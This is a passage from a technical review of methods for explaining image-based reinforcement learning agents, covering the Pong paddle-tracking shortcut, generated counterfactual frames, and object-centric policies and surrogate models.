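**Estimating the numbers.** It is easier to estimate the ball's total effect from recorded play than to work out how much of that effect is direct. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 for the ball's height, 3 for the paddle's noise and 5 for the additional random variation in the action score. With 100 independent frames, a regression of the action score on the ball alone would estimate the total effect of 0.83 with a typical error of about 0.03. A regression on both objects would estimate the direct effect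 of 0.2 with a typical error of about 0.15, so the estimate could easily be 0 or 0.4. The error is larger because the paddle and the ball move together so closely that the frames contain little information about what each does alone.

To avoid this problem, one can move the paddle in the images, leave the ball where it is, and run the policy network on the result. This measures the 0.7 directly, so only the equation for the game has to come from the record.

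A real paddle needs a few frames to catch up with the ball, so the ball's effect on the action builds up over time. Suppose the paddle covers half of the remaining distance in each frame. If the ball jumps up by one pixel and stays there, the action score at first rises by only 0.2, since the paddle hasn't moved yet. One frame later the rise is 0.52, then 0.67, then 0.75, and it approaches 0.83. The ball's total effect depends on how many frames later the action is measured, and an explanation should state this delay. After the agent returns the ball, its own actions also influence the ball's path, so a model that covers longer periods needs equations for that influence.

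### The shortcut in real Pong agents

The example resembles a flaw that Delfosse and colleagues discovered in trained Pong agents. They built an agent whose policy is a decision tree over objects and the relations between them. In one situation, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led them to compare the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball, and they found a correlation above 99%. The console also makes the ball flicker, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

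They then took agents that had mastered normal Pong and tested them with the opponent either invisible or frozen. With an invisible opponent, both the image-based agents and those with decision trees scored no better than random policies. Agents trained by deep Q-learning failed in the same way.

To repair the decision-tree agents, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agents receive. The resulting agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. This shows that a player doesn't need to see the opponent to do well, so the failure was not due to a lack of necessary information.

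A later study gives exact scores. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained agents that all won normal Pong by the maximum of 21 points, then froze the opponent whenever the ball was approaching the agent:

| What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey frames, as in the standard network | 21 | −4.4 | – |
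| A list of object positions and other properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The image-based agents lost by about four points on average, with a confidence interval from −11 to 0. They must have returned many balls, or they would have lost by close to 21. The result fits a policy that relies mainly on the paddle but also uses the ball somewhat, as in the invented equations. The agents with a list of objects lost every point. They hadn't learned to use the ball's position even though they received it as a number, so a policy with understandable inputs can have the same flaw. Agents that saw the frames with the background blacked out scored 20, although the study found no consistent benefit in other games.

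Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues cite earlier results in which agents trained on the modified games performed as well as agents trained on the originals. The drop in performance against a frozen opponent therefore comes from what the agents learned in normal Pong, not from the game being harder.

Most of this evidence comes from one research group in Darmstadt, whose studies share several authors. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, from a different group, had already suggested the shortcut. Its agents often won with 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training if the opponent always tracked the ball, but the paper describes them as unsuitable for playing against people.

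Blüml and colleagues extended the test to other games. They made one change to each of 15 games, choosing changes they expected people to cope with. People who had practised on the original versions improved on 13 of the changed games and got worse on two. The most robust deep agent, trained with a method called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents therefore seem to rely often on cues that happen to work in training. However, a lower score shows only that the change affects the agent. In Pong, the researchers could name the cue because they already suspected a specific one and had a way to test it.

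### Where the arrows between objects come from

The invented model has an arrow from the ball to the opponent's paddle. Someone who knows the rules of Pong can draw it by hand. Otherwise, timing gives some evidence for it, because the paddle moves shortly after the ball does. Someone with access to the game's memory can also test the arrow by moving the ball and checking whether the paddle follows, then moving the paddle and checking whether the ball changes course. The ball will change course only if the paddle is in its way.

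This last case is a problem for a fixed skeleton because the paddle affects the ball only when they touch. A skeleton needs an arrow for every effect that can ever occur, so in a game where any two objects can collide, it has arrows between all of them and hardly explains what happens at a particular moment.

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, try to find the causal links that matter in a given situation. In their example, objects sit on a line with positions from 0 to 100. A pusher at 49 moves two units to the right and pushes a block from 50 to 52, while an obstacle sits behind them at 20. Existing definitions count the obstacle as a cause of the block's final position, because the block would have stopped earlier if the obstacle had been in front of it. By the same reasoning, these definitions would count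 every other object in the room as a cause.

To avoid this, they divide all possible states into regions and ask which variables determine the outcome within each region. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ some of the variables and $C$ the rest. A region qualifies as one where only $X$ matters if, for any two of its states $s$ and $s'$ with the same values of $X$,

$$f_Y(s_X, s_C, u) = f_Y(s_X, s'_C, u)$$

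Changing the other variables makes no difference as long as the state stays in the region. With the obstacle at 20, the state is in the region where only the pusher matters, so the obstacle isn't a cause. With the obstacle at 51, the state would be in the region where both matter.

The regions should also use as few variables as possible. Chuck and colleagues multiply the size of each region by the number of variables it needs and look for the division with the smallest sum. Suppose there are 10,000 states and the obstacle is in the way in 200 of them. Listing both variables everywhere gives a sum of 20,000, while listing the obstacle only where it matters gives 9,800 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 10,200.

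Their algorithm, JACI, learns such regions from recorded data. It identified causes more accurately than existing methods based on rules of thumb in a small version of Breakout, a simulated robot that pushes objects, and an artificial test with random vectors. A common rule is that objects affect each other when they are close together. In Pong, this rule would detect the ball bouncing off a paddle but miss the more important arrow from the ball to the opponent, who reacts to the ball from across the screen.

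The same definition could apply to a policy, with the action as the outcome. If a Ms. Pac-Man agent heads for the nearest pellet unless a ghost is close, the explanation for most of its moves would list only the pellet. Chuck and colleagues don't test this. They also start from known positions, so someone who has only images must still segment them first.

### How much of the chain existing studies cover

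None of the studies described so far takes a finished image-based policy, segments its frames, fits equations for how the objects affect each other and computes an object's total effect on the action. Such a study may exist, but the closest ones leave out at least one of these steps:

| Study | Policy acts on images | Objects or variables | Equations between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | Given | Fitted to recorded play | Total effect on the action |
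| Yu and colleagues | No | Given | Learned, including the arrows | Chain from action to reward |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Found with templates | None | Change in Q-value without the object |
| Delfosse and colleagues | Some agents | Read from the game's memory | None | Score when the opponent is hidden or frozen |
| Chuck and colleagues | No policy tested | Given | Learned for each region of states | Causes of an object's movement |

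Blüml and colleagues mention recent attempts to build causal models of the environment into agents. These attempts are meant to improve how agents act, not to explain an existing policy.

The missing study looks feasible for Pong. OCAtari supplies the objects' heights, recorded games supply the equation for the opponent's paddle, and the policy network supplies the equation for the action. Freezing the opponent's paddle would then test the model's predictions, a check that most explanations never get. If the model predicts that only a quarter of the ball's effect will remain with the paddle frozen, one can freeze it, move the ball and check whether the action scores change by a quarter as much as they do when the paddle is free to move.

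## Generated images that show what would have changed the action

Someone has to choose an object before erasing or moving it. Another approach starts from the action instead. A generative model, a network trained to draw images, produces a frame that looks like the current one but is meant to make the policy act differently. A person then compares the two frames. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the current frame. The generated frame, which is missing an enemy, is meant to make it move right.

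Researchers call such a frame a counterfactual state. The term is looser here than in structural causal models, because generating the frame involves neither recovering noise terms nor replacing an equation.

### Searching inside the network for a different action

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced the idea for Atari agents. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, describe the method in more detail. It splits the policy network in two. The early layers turn the frames into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a probability for each action. Several other networks then learn from recordings of the agent's play:

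1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the action probabilities.
2. The generator could ignore the probabilities if the 16 numbers described the whole frame. To prevent this, a discriminator learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The encoder therefore drops whatever reveals the action, and the generator has to infer it from the probabilities.
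3. A separate autoencoder compresses the policy's 256 numbers into 128, which form a space where similar situations lie close together and most points correspond to plausible situations.

To explain a frame, the method starts at the frame's own point $z_0$ in this space and moves in small steps to minimise

$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\left(1 - p_{a'}(z)\right)$$

where $p_{a'}(z)$ is the probability of the desired action $a'$. Suppose three points have squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 from the start, and give the desired action probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their totals are −0.26, −0.42 and −0.30, so the search prefers the middle one. The generator then receives the new action probabilities along with the original 16 numbers and draws the frame.

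"Small" here means small in the policy's internal representation, not in the pixels. The search ends before the image is generated, so the policy is not guaranteed to choose the desired action when given that image.

The generated images have flaws too. One Seaquest frame contains two submarines, although the game only shows one. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear, even though the training ignores tiny errors in easy background pixels to keep them from outweighing small objects. Olson and colleagues warn that such disappearances could matter in Pong, where the ball is tiny.

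### Translating frames from one action to another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. All frames in which the agent goes left form one group, all frames in which it goes right form another, and a single generator $G$ learns to translate a frame $s$ into the group for any desired action $a'$. Its training has three goals:

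- A discriminator should be unable to tell the generated frames from real ones.
- The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, and it should predict $a'$ for the generated frame.
- Translating the frame back to the original action $a$ should restore it, which means keeping $\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$ small.

The last goal discourages the generator from altering irrelevant details, because it would have to restore them afterwards. The goal doesn't limit the size of a change that is easy to undo.

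This training uses the discriminator's prediction, in effect a surrogate model, in place of the policy itself. The method therefore works for any agent whose actions can be recorded, but a generated image may change the discriminator's prediction without changing the policy's action. When Huber and colleagues gave the generated frames to five agents, the agents chose the desired action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. Anyone using these images should run the policy on each one and discard those that don't produce the desired action.

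Skipping the steps that removed duplicate frames and balanced the actions in the training data also lowered the success rate for one Pac-Man agent from 59% to 45%.

These success rates may also include cases where the agent changed its action because the input lacked motion, not because of what the generator drew. The generator draws only one frame, and the researchers copied it four times to fill the agent's input, so nothing in the scene moves. In Pong, this would erase the ball's speed and direction.

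### Using a saliency map to limit the changes

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate all four frames and use the policy itself during training. Their main test case is automated driving, in simulators where a car changes lanes, accelerates or slows down among other vehicles. They also give the generator a saliency map $m$, with values between 0 and 1, and penalise changes outside the salient areas:

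$$\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1$$

where $s'$ is the generated input. Changing a pixel's brightness by 0.5 costs 0.05 where the map has a value of 0.9, and 0.45 where it has a value of 0.1. The map therefore discourages changes elsewhere but doesn't forbid them.

For agents trained by deep Q-learning, the percentages of successful images and of changed pixels were:

| Method | Highway: success | Highway: pixels changed | Pong: success | Pong: pixels changed | Space Invaders: success | Space Invaders: pixels changed |
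|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 99.8 | 99.3 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 100 | 53.1 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 73.9 | 79.5 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 29.6 | 23.9 |
| SAFE-RL | 100 | 57.9 | 94.3 | 55.9 | 46.0 | 19.8 |

Even SAFE-RL changed more than half the pixels on the highway, though many of these changes may be too slight to see. The perfect score for Olson and colleagues' method on Space Invaders is misleading. Samadi and colleagues found that the method kept generating the same scenes, which changed the action but revealed little about the original frame. Huber and colleagues measured only 17% to 18% for the same method and game with different agents, so success rates from one set-up may not hold in another.

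Another test on the highway measured the effects of two parts of the training separately. The saliency penalty reduced the share of changed pixels from 78% to 55% but raised the success rate only from 77% to 81%. Training the generator to predict the saliency map of the new frames alone, without the penalty, raised the success rate to 95%.

The result also depends on whether the saliency map is right. SAFE-RL uses Eigen-CAM, which computes its map from the dominant pattern in the network's internal activations, regardless of which action the agent chose. If the map gives low saliency to an object that the policy relies on, the penalty steers the generator towards changing something else, and the finished image would then seem to confirm the mistaken map.

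In one example, the car was accelerating, and the generator added vehicles all around it to make it slow down. Samadi and colleagues take this and similar images as a sign that the policy is rational. But a single vehicle in front might have been enough, and the image doesn't show which of the added vehicles mattered.

### When several things change at once

This can mislead, as the invented Pong policy from the previous section shows. Its action score is $0.2B + 0.7P$. Suppose the agent moves up when the score is above 40 and otherwise stays still.

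| Frame | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 38 | 34.6 | Stay |
| Generated | 50 | 47 | 42.9 | Up |
| Generated, with the paddle put back | 50 | 38 | 36.6 | Stay |
| Generated, with the ball put back | 40 | 47 | 40.9 | Up |

Someone who compares only the first two frames would probably attribute the change in action to the ball, because a sensible player watches the ball. The other two frames show that moving the paddle was enough. A generator trained on ordinary play would tend to move both, because they nearly always move together and a discriminator would classify a high ball with a low paddle as fake. Making the frames more realistic therefore makes it harder to separate objects that move together.

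Wang and colleagues object to hypothetical states that ignore how variables depend on each other. Generative models partly avoid this problem because they learn from recorded frames which things occur together. But they don't learn which causes which, so a generator may move both the ball and the opponent's paddle even if the user wants to change only the paddle. The generated frame is then closer to a "backtracking" counterfactual, in which something earlier was different.

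One remedy is to undo the generated frame's changes one at a time, as in the table. This requires a mask for each changed object, so the approach still needs segmentation. Three changed objects have eight combinations of old and new positions, which are easy to test, but ten objects have 1,024.

### Similar pictures, distant states

Two game states can also look almost the same but be many moves apart, for example when Pac-Man is on opposite sides of a wall. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches through sequences of actions instead of images. Starting from the current state, it builds a tree of possible continuations and looks for a state in which the agent would choose the desired action. It ranks a sequence higher if it is short, if the agent would be likely to choose it, and if its outcome depends little on chance.

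RACCER's states are all possible because they come from playing the game. In a small grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon, only 76% of GANterfactual-RL's states were possible under the rules, and 58% led to the desired action. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, but the agents in these tests received short descriptions of the state, so the comparison is not quite fair. RACCER found no state for about a quarter of the requests in the grid world. In roughly two thirds of these cases, a well-trained agent would never have chosen the desired action.

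Because RACCER searches only states the agent can reach, its images show what would have to happen next for the agent to choose the other action, rather than what would have changed its action at that moment. The restriction can also hide a shortcut, such as relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If the paddle follows the ball in every reachable state, the search will never produce a frame that separates them.

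*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a model to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. In a study, seeing these states made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

### What people learn from the images

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people without expertise in machine learning to rate the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference of almost one point between real and generated frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), but this doesn't show that the two look alike. After seeing ten explanations, 15 participants rated their understanding of the agent higher than before,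 8 rated it lower, and 7 gave the same rating (p = 0.098).

The 2021 study by Olson and colleagues gave participants a task with a correct answer, which was to identify a flawed agent. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents that scored similarly, one normal and one that couldn't see its own ship. Sixty participants watched both agents play and guessed which was flawed, then guessed again after seeing ten explanations per agent. Half the participants saw explanations with generated frames. The other half saw the most similar recorded frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

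| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Named the flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The recorded frames were fully realistic but often differed from the original in many ways, which confused people. According to one passage in the paper, the frames significantly helped participants identify the flawed agent, but the paper's results contradict this.

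The generated frames suited the task because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images. People could find the flaw by noticing what stayed the same, without understanding how the agent used anything else. The researchers had also adjusted the method to make larger changes for the flawed agent, which may have made the unmoving ship easier to notice.

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards, one for the standard game score, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five situations per agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, earning at most one point per agent. Those who saw no generated images averaged 0.80 points out of 3, those who saw the older method's images averaged 1.18, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's images averaged 1.65, significantly higher than in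 either other group.

Uneven exclusions make the advantage over no images less certain. Each group started with 30 people, but after exclusions the GANterfactual-RL group had 23 and the group without images still had 30. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the generated images, which could only apply to the groups that had them, so the people left in those groups may have been more attentive.

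The images didn't help participants choose the agent that was better at earning points or surviving. Participants also weren't more satisfied with the explanations, and some complained about visual errors. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing an agent also requires knowing which strategy works best in Pac-Man.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether people could predict two agents' actions in new grid-world situations. The 63 participants who had seen RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time, and the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's were right 70.94% of the time (p = 0.0185). The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. When participants had to choose the agent that better suited a given goal, they were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, but the difference was not significant.

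### Diffusion models and tests in the real world

Newer image generators often use diffusion, in which a network trained to remove noise from images creates a picture by cleaning up random noise step by step. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines diffusion with the idea behind SAFE-RL to explain image classifiers. A visual explanation selects the region to change, and the diffusion model helps redraw it. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) extends diffusion-based explanations to networks that output a number. This could suit policies that output a steering angle, although Ha and Bender tested it on faces and artificial images. They found that which features changed depended on the predicted value, so one image pair may not explain the network's behaviour at other values.

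*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses diffusion to edit driving scenes. An object detector lists what is in the camera image, a vision-language model proposes at most one edit, and a diffusion model makes it. The researchers then rerun the driving model with its other inputs held fixed and measure how its internal features respond. Making only one edit reduces the problem of several objects moving together, but the diffusion model can still alter other parts of the image by accident. The method tests a proposed change instead of searching for one that would alter the action.

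*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) edits out the object that a driving model's written reasoning cites as relevant to its action, then checks whether the reasoning and the planned path change. If only the reasoning changes, the object probably wasn't affecting the path in the way the reasoning suggested.

Diffusion models can also predict what would have followed a different action. *Look Back* (2026) does this for Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Its predictions keep the random events of the original run and change only what follows from the new action, much as a structural causal model keeps the original noise terms. The predictions are meant to train better policies, not to explain them. None of these diffusion studies searches for a frame that would make a trained reinforcement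 learning policy choose a different action.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. SAFE-RL's driving simulators, which show cars as coloured boxes, are hardly more realistic.

One can check a generated scene outside a simulator by arranging real objects to match it. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) generated an additional obstacle that should make a small wheeled robot reverse. When the researchers put a cardboard box in a similar position, the robot began by reversing, as predicted. The robot's sensor measures distances instead of taking pictures, but one could test a generated camera image the same way.

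## Policies and surrogate models built on extracted features

The methods described so far start from a trained policy and look for objects in its input images. Another approach is to extract the objects first and train a policy on them alone, or to fit a surrogate model that imitates a policy using extracted features. The explanation can then refer directly to the model's inputs, so readers don't have to guess which object a bright patch in a saliency map represents.

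An explanation of a policy trained on extracted features applies only to that policy. In the frozen-opponent test, the Pong agents that Blüml and colleagues trained on ordinary frames relied on the opponent's paddle, while those that saw only the objects did well without relying on it. Someone who studied the object-based agents to understand the frame-based ones would miss this shortcut. A surrogate model does describe the original policy, but only to the extent that it imitates that policy, and the imitation can fail on inputs unlike those used to fit the surrogate.

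### Hiding everything except the objects

Those Pong agents come from a method called OCCAM. An extractor draws a box around each object, and the program blanks out everything outside the boxes. The policy is otherwise a standard one, a convolutional network that receives a stack of four small frames and learns by PPO. Blüml and colleagues compared four versions on 12 Atari games:

- Object masks keep the picture inside each box.
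- Binary masks paint every box white.
- Class masks give each category of object its own shade.
- Planes give each category a separate black-and-white image.

They trained every agent on the original games and then changed the games. The scores before and after some of the changes were:

| Change | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: new player colours | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
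| Breakout: redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| River Raid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Pong: frozen opponent | 21 → −4.4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11.3 | 21 → 12.4 |

A binary mask contains no colour, so recolouring an object can't affect the policy as long as the extractor still finds the object. This makes the results in the first three rows less surprising. The boxes came from OCAtari, which has code for each game and can read object positions from the console's memory. A segmenter that works from the image might fail to find objects in the new colours.

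The evidence on the Pong shortcut is weaker. Each version had only three training runs, and the confidence intervals for binary masks and planes run from just below zero to 20, so some of these agents probably kept the shortcut. Agents trained on ordinary, unmasked frames with C51, a variant of deep Q-learning, scored 18 against the frozen opponent. The ranking also changed when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, as it had in training, with object masks scoring 12.1 and planes 16.9.

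Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking, together with the network's tendency to combine nearby pixels, leads the agent to rely on the ball because the ball touches its paddle. But the standard network also combines nearby pixels, and Pong's background is almost plain, so it is unclear why hiding it should matter so much.

Masking did not help much when the rules changed. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. With all the cars parked at the edge of the screen, crossing is trivial, yet scores fell from more than 30 points to fewer than 8 for every PPO agent, masked or not.

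OCCAM's policy is still a neural network, so one can't read its rule for choosing an action. However, masking guarantees that pixels outside the boxes have no direct effect on the action, which a saliency map can only suggest.

### One token per segment

*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) gives the policy a list of segments instead of an edited image. At each step, a detector called YOLO-World draws boxes around objects that match the user's words, such as "robot", "gripper" and "small box". A fast version of Segment Anything turns these boxes into masks. A pretrained network divides the image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. SegDAC then averages the lists of all patches that overlap a mask by at least four pixels to get one token for that segment. The policy receives these tokens, the position of each box and the state of the robot's joints.

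Brown and Berseth tested SegDAC on eight simulated tasks, such as pushing a cube or putting an apple in a bowl. It learned about as fast as DrQ-v2, a strong image-based method. They also tested it with changes to the camera, lighting, colours and textures. Under the hardest changes, DrQ-v2 lost over 90% of its return, and SegDAC's return was 88% higher than that of the best competitor, SAM-G, which also uses segmentation. But when the table took on a confusing colour, SegDAC's return fell by 68% on the task of picking up a cube and by 81% on the task of pulling one with a tool.

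SegDAC received images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the other methods received images of 84 by 84, which may explain part of its lead. But separating the objects also seems to help in itself. When Brown and Berseth averaged the same pretrained features over the whole image instead of over each segment, this version did worse on seven of the eight tasks.

SegDAC can show how much attention each segment receives. In a task where the robot stands a peg upright, the peg gets about 75% of the attention early on, and in the apple task, the apple gets about 50%. In tasks where the robot moves an object to a goal, attention tends to shift to the goal once the robot holds the object.

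These percentages are easier to read than a heat map, but like attention weights in general, they don't measure how much each object affects the network's output. They also come from the critic, which estimates the value of an action. The actor, which chooses the action, is a separate network with its own attention weights, so it could attend mostly to the bowl while the critic attends mostly to the apple.

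A more direct test would be to delete a segment's token and run the actor again. This would be fairer than erasing pixels, because the number of segments can vary between 5 and 21 within one episode and the actor therefore has experience with missing tokens. The deletion would still be incomplete, because the pretrained network mixes information from the whole image into every patch. Brown and Berseth mention this mixing as an advantage, since the policy can keep working when an object briefly disappears from the list of segments, but it is a drawback for causal explanation because the bowl's token may still carry information about the apple.

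The tokens also make poor causal variables. The segments covering the robot's arm merge and split between frames, so "segment 4" doesn't refer to the same thing throughout an episode.

### Named features and a readable tree

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) aims for variables that have names. Its system, iTRACE, uses models that process both images and text to do work that usually falls to a person:

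1. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and some example images, and lists the features that matter. For the game Skiing, these are the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, plus the skier's sideways speed.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that computes these features from Segment Anything's masks. The researchers asked for the code 50 times, discarded versions that crashed or always returned the same values, and kept the version whose outputs were the most common.
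3. A small convolutional network learns to reproduce the code's results directly from images, because running the segmentation at every step would be about 20,000 times slower.
4. PPO trains a decision tree that chooses actions from the features.

Each branching point in the tree compares one feature $x_k$ with a threshold. During training, the comparison is gradual, so that the algorithm can adjust it with gradients, and in use it becomes a strict yes or no:

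$$y = \sigma\left(\alpha(w x_k - b)\right) \;\;\text{in training}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } \alpha(w x_k - b) > 0 \;\;\text{in use}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each path ends with one linear formula per action, and each formula uses only a few features.

The paper tested iTRACE on a highway simulator, Skiing, and a grid world where the agent looks for a red ball. In all three, the tree did better than an ordinary neural network with the same features and came close to a network that learned from the images. The language models also wrote complete decision trees for choosing actions, but the paper reports that they can't produce valid policies this way.

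A reader can trace a single decision through the tree. In the grid world, with a wall to the agent's left and an object four squares ahead and one to the side, the path led to "forward". When no object was in view, it led to "turn left", which makes sense as a way to search. The researchers did not test whether people understand the trees, and cite an earlier study of similar ones. The process isn't fully automatic, since they adapted the code for the skier's speed by hand.

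A tree like this makes the direct effect of each feature easy to calculate, because the features are the policy's only input. But a feature's name describes what the small network was trained to estimate, and the network may base its estimate on something else in the image. Suppose the same method were used for Pong. In recorded play, the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, and it is larger and easier to find. With the toy numbers from earlier sections, the network could estimate "height of the ball" from the paddle alone with an error of only about 3 pixels. The tree's rule would then be "if the ball is above 50, move up", even though the action depended on the paddle.

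The paper's accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this, because they come from comparing the network with the code on ordinary frames. Most of the errors are small, although one highway feature had a mean squared error of 1.153. To find the problem in Pong, one would have to freeze the opponent's paddle and check whether the "ball" feature still follows the ball.

### Selecting the relevant parts during training

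Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn which parts of its input matter for which reward. Their method applies when the reward is a sum of several parts. In Gopher, for instance, the agent can hit the gopher or fill its holes. An encoder $\psi$ turns the image $s$ into a set of factors, and a learned mask $m^i$ picks out those that belong to reward $i$:

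$$\bar\alpha^i = m^i(s) \odot \psi(s)$$

Training has three goals. The factors selected for a reward should be enough to predict it, contain as little other information as possible, and carry little information about the other rewards. Each reward then has its own Q-value. Suppose going left has Q-values of 0.6 for hitting the gopher and 0.1 for filling holes, while going right has 0.2 and 0.4. The totals are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent goes left, and the explanation is that it expects to hit the gopher. The mask shows which parts of the input that expectation depends on.

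This last step is valid only if the Q-value is computed from the selected factors alone. Lu and colleagues compare such agents with agents whose Q-values are computed from the full state. In the full-state agents, the mask shows what predicts the reward, but the agent could be using other parts of the state. They examine Q-learning with rewards that are already separated, because learning the split and the policy together can become unstable. Poor factors make it hard to learn a good policy, and a poor policy collects data that don't help find better factors.

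Lu and colleagues also use prior knowledge about which parts of the image are not causes, such as the displayed score in Atari games. They alter these parts and train the encoder to give the same output as before. This can make a new agent ignore the score. But it would be wrong to assume that the score is not a cause when explaining an existing agent that depends on it, as the agent in the Amidar experiments did.

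Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency maps to improve the policy itself. Their agents learn from recorded movements without any reward and receive a task only later. At each training step, the method computes the gradient of the estimated value with respect to the image $o$ and keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients, which gives a masked image $o_\alpha$. The encoder $f$ then has to support two predictions, the next state $s'$ (by a model $D$) and the action $a$ that led to it (by a model $I$), from both versions of the image:

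$$L = \lVert D(f(o),a) - s' \rVert^2 + \lVert I(f(o),s') - a \rVert^2 + \beta\left(\lVert D(f(o_\alpha),a) - s' \rVert^2 + \lVert I(f(o_\alpha),s') - a \rVert^2\right)$$

An encoder that uses saliency maps reportedly achieved the best results so far for image-based reinforcement learning on 16 simulated control tasks. In one task, where a walker has to stand, value estimates learned from images matched the actual returns less well than estimates learned from measured quantities. The encoder closed most of this gap. The comparison doesn't show how much the saliency maps contributed, because the encoder also learned to make predictions from the full image.

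The resulting policy is no more readable than before. Its saliency maps look more focused on the walker's body, but such maps were used to train the encoder, so a focused map is weak evidence that the policy relies on the right features. The method wouldn't necessarily remove a shortcut either. In Pong, the next state includes the opponent's paddle, so training an encoder to predict that state encourages it to retain information about the paddle.

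### A surrogate with sixteen unnamed features

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) explains agents by fitting simple models to their decisions. The agents learned to play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner through deep Q-learning, PPO or A2C. Their networks compress each stack of frames into 16 numbers, which serve as the features.

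SILVER first measures how much each feature contributes to an action with Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing a team's earnings among its members. If $v(C)$ is the policy's average output when only the features in the set $C$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(B_R \text{ and } i) - v(B_R)\right]$$

where $R$ runs through all $n!$ orders in which one could reveal the $n$ features, and $B_R$ is the set of features revealed before $i$. The value is therefore the average change in the output when feature $i$ becomes known.

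The average in $v(C)$ covers states that the policy actually visits, so correlated features share the credit. For example, the toy agent steers to the height of the ball and ignores the opponent. In a frame where both are 20 pixels above their average, knowing the ball's height raises the expected output by 20. Knowing only the opponent's height raises it by about 19.6, because the opponent's height is a good predictor of the ball's. The Shapley values are 10.2 for the ball and 9.8 for the opponent, although moving the opponent wouldn't change the action.

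Next, the method groups the Shapley values of the recorded states into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it picks the state closest to halfway between them, then labels that state with the action the original policy would take, a step called "RL-guided labelling". This gives 36 labelled states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18. The method then trains a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression on these states.

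So few examples give a model with 16 inputs little to learn from, and they are all supposed to be borderline cases. The linear regression is further limited because it treats the action numbers as quantities, although they are arbitrary labels. It predicts a number and rounds down, so 6.37 means action 6, and a state halfway between actions 2 and 8 would get action 5, which may have nothing to do with either. The linear regression was generally the weakest of the three models.

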